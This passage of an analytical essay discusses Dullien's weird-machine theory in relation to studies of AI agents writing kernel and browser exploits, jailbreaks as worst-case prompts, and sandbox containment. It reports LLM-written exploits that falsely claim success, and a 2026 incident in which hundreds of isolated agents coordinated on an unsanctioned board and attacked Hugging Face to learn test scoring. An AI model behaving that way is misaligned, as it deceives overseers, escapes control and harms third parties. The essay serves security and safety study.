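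Two hours is not much time, however. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours with the mitigations off, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) set much looser limits, allowing their agents up to $1,250 for each flaw. They started from published Linux fixes and tested whether agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, could exploit the same flaws on Android systems that had not yet received the fixes. The final tests ran with Android's production defences on, including CFI.

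The agents exploited 17 of the 38 flaws that they could trigger from an ordinary app. The median success took 14.3 hours of agent time and cost $321. Including the failures and the initial screening, the cost per exploit was $1,692. Sixteen of the 21 failed attempts ended because the budget ran out. In these experiments, mitigations mostly raised the price of an exploit, which is roughly how Dullien and Payer both describe their effect, and a small criminal group could afford that price.

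Shehada and Qian also had the agents adapt each exploit to two other versions of the Android kernel, and all 34 attempts succeeded. The median cost was $11.59 for a newer version in the same series and $32.51 for a neighbouring series, or about 4% and 10% of the median cost of the original exploit. This supports the idea of a one-off cost, although Dullien meant something slightly different, a workaround that an attacker reuses for new flaws in the same target. There is evidence for that too, because the same techniques recur across the 17 exploits. Most of these techniques come from earlier published work, so the agents were often reusing workarounds that people had developed years before.

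The evidence on CFI also supports Dullien's theory, but it does not establish his strongest claim, which is about perfect CFI. Many of the Android exploits succeeded by changing data, such as the kernel's record of a process's privileges, and one redirected a call to a function that CFI allows. Attackers can thus do great damage within the limits of real CFI. But neither these experiments nor Heelan's, where CFI covered only the interpreter itself, tested perfect CFI, so the only evidence about it is still Dullien's own toy example.

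None of these studies tested Dullien's preference for detecting weird states. Wang and colleagues enabled stack cookies, which detect corruption, together with ASLR, which only hides addresses, and their results do not separate the effects of the two. A proper test would give the same agents the same budget to exploit the same flaws under each kind of defence in turn.

Like the experts, the agents are prone to calling a flaw harmless when it is not. Two of the weaker models in *ExploitGym*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often gave up early after judging a flaw unexploitable. GPT-5.4, by contrast, built a working exploit, with the mitigations off, from a V8 bug that crashed only the debugging version and caused just a harmless error in the normal one. In the Android study, the agents abandoned five flaws because they saw no way to full control. No published exploit has shown them wrong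 about those five, but Wang and colleagues could not say which of their own unsolved tasks were impossible, and more searching cannot settle that. Heelan's automatic verifier can confirm an exploit in seconds, but there is no equivalent for confirming that a flaw cannot be exploited.

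## What Dullien has said about AI, and how much of it follows from the theory

In 2017, the year he released the preprint of his paper, Dullien gave a keynote at the ZeroNights conference in Moscow on the role of AI in security, for both attackers and defenders. He returned to the subject on 24 February 2024 in a 45-minute talk at a Ringzer0 conference in Austin. In the abstract, *Revisiting 2017* (2024), he promised to discuss what had changed since 2017 and what had not. The organisers link to a recording of the 2024 talk, but the abstract seems to be the only written record of either talk, and it gives none of his conclusions.

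He set out his views more fully in two blog posts, from July 2024 and July 2025. Neither post mentions the paper or weird machines, so any link between the theory and his views on AI is a reader's inference.

### Against a sudden takeoff

The 2024 post, *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)*, is a polemic against the "fast takeoff" scenario, in which a machine more capable than any human improves itself, gains an immense technological lead and kills everyone before anyone can stop it. Dullien took his version of the scenario from a podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of such an outcome.

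Much of his case concerns experiments. He once got drunk with another mathematician and tried to bias a coin with pliers and tape. Biased coins are common in probability exercises, but they found it very hard to get even a reliable 52:48 split from a real coin. Dullien argues that a model trained only on text could never learn this, because it cannot tell a thought experiment from a real one. People also don't write down much of their practical knowledge. He assumes that Chinese state hackers have stolen every document the major chipmakers ever put on a computer, and notes that these documents have not been enough to make cutting-edge chips.

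He also doubts that a machine could defeat humanity without warning. Military planners use random numbers in wargames because moves often fail, and almost every useful move gives the opponent an opening. A superintelligence would have to take risks based on uncertain data, so he expects any such conflict to be long and to give people several chances to respond.

Dullien distinguishes Go, where the program AlphaGo beat the best human players, from the physical world. He points out that the rules of Go are known and never change, and that a program can evaluate positions and play out many possible games with little computation. In the physical world, nobody can accurately simulate even a tap splashing into a sink. People have to discover the rules by experiment, opponents change them, and every test takes time or resources. He makes a partial exception for software, because generations of chip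 engineers have given programmers an environment where theory is close to practice "most of the time". His arguments are therefore mainly about the physical world, and they give little reason to expect slow progress inside a computer.

### Is exploit writing like Go?

A reader can apply these conditions to exploit writing, although Dullien does not. An attacker with a copy of the target has its code and the processor's manual, which together determine what every input does in every weird state. Nobody has tabulated these effects, so the attacker, like a Go player, knows the rules but has to discover their consequences. The rules stay fixed until the vendor ships an update, although address randomisation hides part of the program's starting state. If the target is a remote service whose code the attacker has never seen, the rules are largely unknown.

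The attacker does not need to simulate the target, because a copy of a program is as good as the original. An agent can crash the copy, restore it and try again thousands of times. The lesson of the biased coin still holds, but here the real experiment is easy to run. In another thought experiment, Dullien gives an orca all of humanity's written knowledge and a keyboard for sending emails, and asks how quickly it could carry out a plot to kill humanity. He argues that intelligence achieves little without hands. A model that can run commands, however, can act directly on software.

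Evaluation is also easy, because an automatic test like Heelan's can recognise a finished exploit. A Go program must also judge unfinished games, and partial results can similarly be judged in exploit writing. When Anthropic tested its models on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it counted the cases in which a model gained control of a processor register without completing the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 and reached register control in 29 more cases. Both models faced the same kind of task, with the same rules and method of checking success. Dullien's conditions can therefore help explain why machines could become good at this work, but not when they would.

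The check also has to test the right thing. *Hacking using AI-written exploits* describes tests in which humans found that almost all of a set of LLM-written attacks were fake. Some printed "[Success]" without touching the target. Others contained a simplified copy of the vulnerable code and attacked that, or used ordinary permissions to create the file that was supposed to prove the break-in. Dullien's definition clearly rules out all of them because none violates a security property of the real target. Relying on the agent's own report is easy, but it doesn't test for such a violation.

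Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* separates exploit development from vulnerability discovery, and the comparison with Go fits exploit development better. Someone reading code for flaws ends up with a list of suspicious lines and still has to find out which ones matter. The comparison is weakest for attacks on a live network, which Heelan treated separately, because the defenders can change the rules during the game.

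### New ideas from old text

More broadly, Dullien wrote in the 2024 post that he did not see how an LLM's next-token prediction could lead to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm shift. After such a shift, scientists write differently, so their earlier writing, which a model learns to imitate, is a poor sample of what they write afterward. Dullien acknowledged the counterargument that models can pick up new knowledge from their prompts, but thought this ability was extremely limited.

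On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solutions to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

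Training on older mathematics evidently did not confine the model to older constructions. A paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense would also change which questions a field asks and what it accepts as an answer. In this case, humans had posed the question, and mathematicians already agreed on what a proof is. A narrower version of Dullien's doubt, about whether a model can produce such a shift, therefore still stands, but it is much weaker than the claim that a model can only rearrange what it has read.

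The proof also meets his conditions for AlphaGo, since the rules of logic do not change and OpenAI supplied a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. A reader of the 2024 post could therefore have predicted success from the passage on Go or failure from the passage on Kuhn. The 2025 post suggests a way to reconcile them. Dullien lists text that computers generate and validate automatically among the training material for LLMs. A model trained on such text imitates more than human writing, so his argument about old and new writing is weaker in fields where computers can check the results.

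### Text as a path through space

In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), Dullien objects to attributing human qualities to language models. He describes each word as a point in a high-dimensional space and a text as a path through such points. The model takes the most recent part of the path, up to a maximum length, and calculates a probability for each possible next point. The next point is then drawn at random according to those probabilities. Developers train the model to mimic human text, then use examples and counterexamples to steer it away from paths they do not want.

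Dullien is baffled when people credit such a function with consciousness, ethics or values. He compares asking whether it might "wake up" to asking a meteorologist whether a weather simulation might. But he also says that LLMs solve many problems no earlier algorithm could, expects them to keep improving rapidly, and thinks their effect may rival that of electrification.

Dullien wants to replace talk of values with a calculation. For one output sequence y of k tokens, following a prefix x, the model itself supplies every factor of the probability:

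P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_k | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1})

Let U be the set of undesirable sequences of that length. The probability that the model produces any of them is the sum

P(U | x) = Σ P(y | x), taken over all y in U

Dullien describes this in words and says that nobody can currently compute it. One obstacle is the number of possible sequences, which is 10^500 for sequences of 100 tokens when there are 100,000 possible tokens. He puts more weight on another obstacle, that people can describe "undesirable" only by example. Without a definition of U, nobody knows which terms to add up.

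### What carries over from the paper

This difficulty resembles the paper's problem of missing specifications, although the comparison is an inference. Engineers cannot prove that a program does only what it should unless they have written down what that is, and they cannot prove that a model never produces forbidden outputs if those outputs are defined only by examples.

His account of prompts also resembles his account of exploits. In the paper, input is a program for the machine that receives it. In the post, people steer a model by giving it prefixes, and for any undesirable sequence shorter than c they can pick the prefix that makes it most probable. This last claim is weaker than it sounds, because one of a finite number of prefixes must always give the highest probability, and that probability may still be tiny. Prefixes are also less dependable than the weird machine's instructions,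 since a prefix only changes how probable an output is, while pressing minus on an empty bottle machine always produces a tally of 255.

The closest parallel between the paper and the post is that both treat safety as a bound on a probability. In the paper's security game, the bound must hold for every program the attacker might send. In the post, Dullien wishes he could say that a model will generate an undesirable sequence once in every N evaluations, which sounds like an average over ordinary use. The two can differ enormously. Suppose a model gives instructions for making a poison once in a billion ordinary requests, but half the time when a request starts with one peculiar prefix. An attacker who knows that prefix will use it, so the average over ordinary requests doesn't limit the attacker's chance of success.

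A bound in the spirit of the paper would therefore have to cover the worst prefix:

P(U | x) ≤ ε for every prefix x that the attacker can send

Here ε is the highest acceptable probability, and an attacker model defines which prefixes are possible. For instance, the attacker may control the whole prompt or only a web page that the model reads. Dullien mentions both the average rate and the most dangerous prefix in his post, but does not combine them. The paper shows how to combine them, which is probably the most useful thing it can add to his view of AI safety.

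### A program without an intended machine

The parallel fails because a weird state is defined relative to an intended machine, and nobody has specified one for an LLM. One candidate is the machine that carries out the network's arithmetic correctly. Every state of the computer is then sane or transitory as long as the chips work, and no output counts as an exploit, however harmful. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, would result from a fault in the design, as when a customer pulls the bottle back out on a string.

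The other candidate is an ideal assistant that never produces anything undesirable. To use it, somebody would have to list the assistant's states and say which network states represent each one. Nobody can do either, so there is no mapping to separate sane states from weird ones. Calling a jailbreak a program for a weird machine is therefore only a metaphor. The rival definition by Paykin and colleagues does not help, because the only source code to compare the model with is the code that performs the arithmetic.

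Developers of ordinary software can usually specify at least the part that matters, for example that a web page must not read the user's files. They train a language model on examples because nobody knows how to write down the function they want, but they can still specify the software around the model, such as the sandbox that restricts what it can reach. *Weird Machine Compositors* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) applies the idea of weird machines to software of this kind, the platforms that connect AI models to other programs and to stored passwords, though it takes its framework from Bratus and his colleagues.

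### Do human words help?

The blogger Sean Goedecke agrees with Dullien that LLMs are functions from text to text, but in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs* he defends describing them in human terms. He points out that most people only use assistants, which developers have trained beyond raw text prediction to write as a single human personality might. He argues that calling OpenAI's model 4o more obsequious than its model o3 is therefore a compact way to state a real difference. He compares this to calling a television character unpleasant, which nobody mistakes for a claim about a living person. He also gives a moral reason. He doubts that LLMs have an inner life but isn't certain, and he thinks people have usually erred by showing too little empathy.

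The argument about personality bears on Dullien's own problem, because a word like "obsequious" describes part of the undesirable set without listing every example. It covers countless outputs, and people can recognise new cases when they see them. Such a word is too vague to yield a bound, but an evaluator could have people label a sample of outputs and estimate how often the model produces obsequious ones.

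In the Hacker News discussion of Dullien's post, one commenter objected that LLMs have hidden state and can produce tokens that conflict with it to reach a later outcome. Others replied that these models compute everything afresh from the preceding text, so nothing hidden persists from one token to the next. The text so far and the fixed weights do determine the next probabilities, as Dullien's description requires. But the intermediate calculations contain information that the output doesn't reveal. Another participant thought much of the disagreement was about wording, since people who say that a model "wants" something may mean no more than when they say that water wants to go downhill.

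In *There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking*, Giancotti compares the dispute with a much older one in biology about whether scientists may say that eyes evolved "so that" animals could see. He cites the primatologist Frans de Waal, who suspected that some chimpanzees gave false alarms to distract others from stolen food. De Waal argued that describing this as deception was useful because researchers could derive testable predictions from it. Judging a description by whether it yields such predictions is better than a general ban on human words, and researchers can do this for AI agents without first settling whether the agents have minds.

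### A sequence generator with access to a shell

In his post, Dullien says he is unsurprised that an AI agent might become a threat from inside an organisation, because someone has connected a random sequence generator to a shell (the program through which users give commands to a computer) and "literally anything can happen". But he is baffled by the suggestion that the generator, which he compares to dice, could conspire against its owner.

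Later in 2025 he co-authored a tool that makes this connection. *RAPTOR*, by Evron, Cuthbert and colleagues, combines Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with established tools for analysing programs and feeding them unusual inputs. The agent looks for vulnerabilities, writes exploits and proposes patches. It carries out safe operations by itself and asks the user before dangerous ones. The five authors, of whom Dullien is the third, call it a quick hack held together by "vibe coding and duct tape".

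RAPTOR is poor evidence of what Dullien believes, because its documentation does not identify which author contributed which ideas. It does show that he takes LLMs seriously as security tools. According to the documentation, writing exploits requires the leading commercial models, and models run on a user's own computer often produce broken code. In the supporting benchmark, which is labeled very experimental, the commercial models reportedly produced "compilable C code" at about three cents per vulnerability. Compilable code falls far short of an exploit under Dullien's definition, since a program can compile and still do nothing to its target.

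Users can also load one of nine "expert personas", including one named after both Halvar Flake and Charlie Miller, another security researcher. In the vocabulary of the 2025 post, this persona is a prefix that makes certain sequences more probable. It also illustrates Goedecke's point, because its authors found a person's name a convenient label for the output they wanted. Apart from updates to RAPTOR, Dullien does not appear to have said anything publicly about AI in 2026, including about that year's incidents.

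The most relevant of these is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that their main motive was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Dullien's description explains part of this. A system that can write attacks and reach the internet might attack someone even if it is neither malicious nor conscious. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world*, likewise thinks that the greatest danger may come from machines that do exactly what people ask. The two views differ, however, because Dullien compares the system to dice, which do not follow instructions.

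The description doesn't explain why the attack took the form it did. If literally anything can happen, no outcome is more expected than another, yet hundreds of agents worked towards the same one. Dullien could answer, correctly, that the training and the prompts had made these sequences probable. But to say which sequences he means, he would have to describe them as the ones that lead to information about scoring, which again explains the agents' behaviour by a goal. METR's account also meets de Waal's standard, because it suggests an experiment. If researchers told the agents beforehand how the test was scored, break-ins should become rarer, which the remark about dice gives no reason to expect.

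In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, which treats the recent break-ins by AI agents as both a failure of alignment and a lapse in ordinary security practice. The signatories want more research on alignment and, in the meantime, want organisations to keep models capable of such attacks disconnected from the internet by default. Dullien's paper is more useful for containment than for alignment, because the developers of a sandbox can specify what it must never let through, even if nobody can do the same for the model inside.
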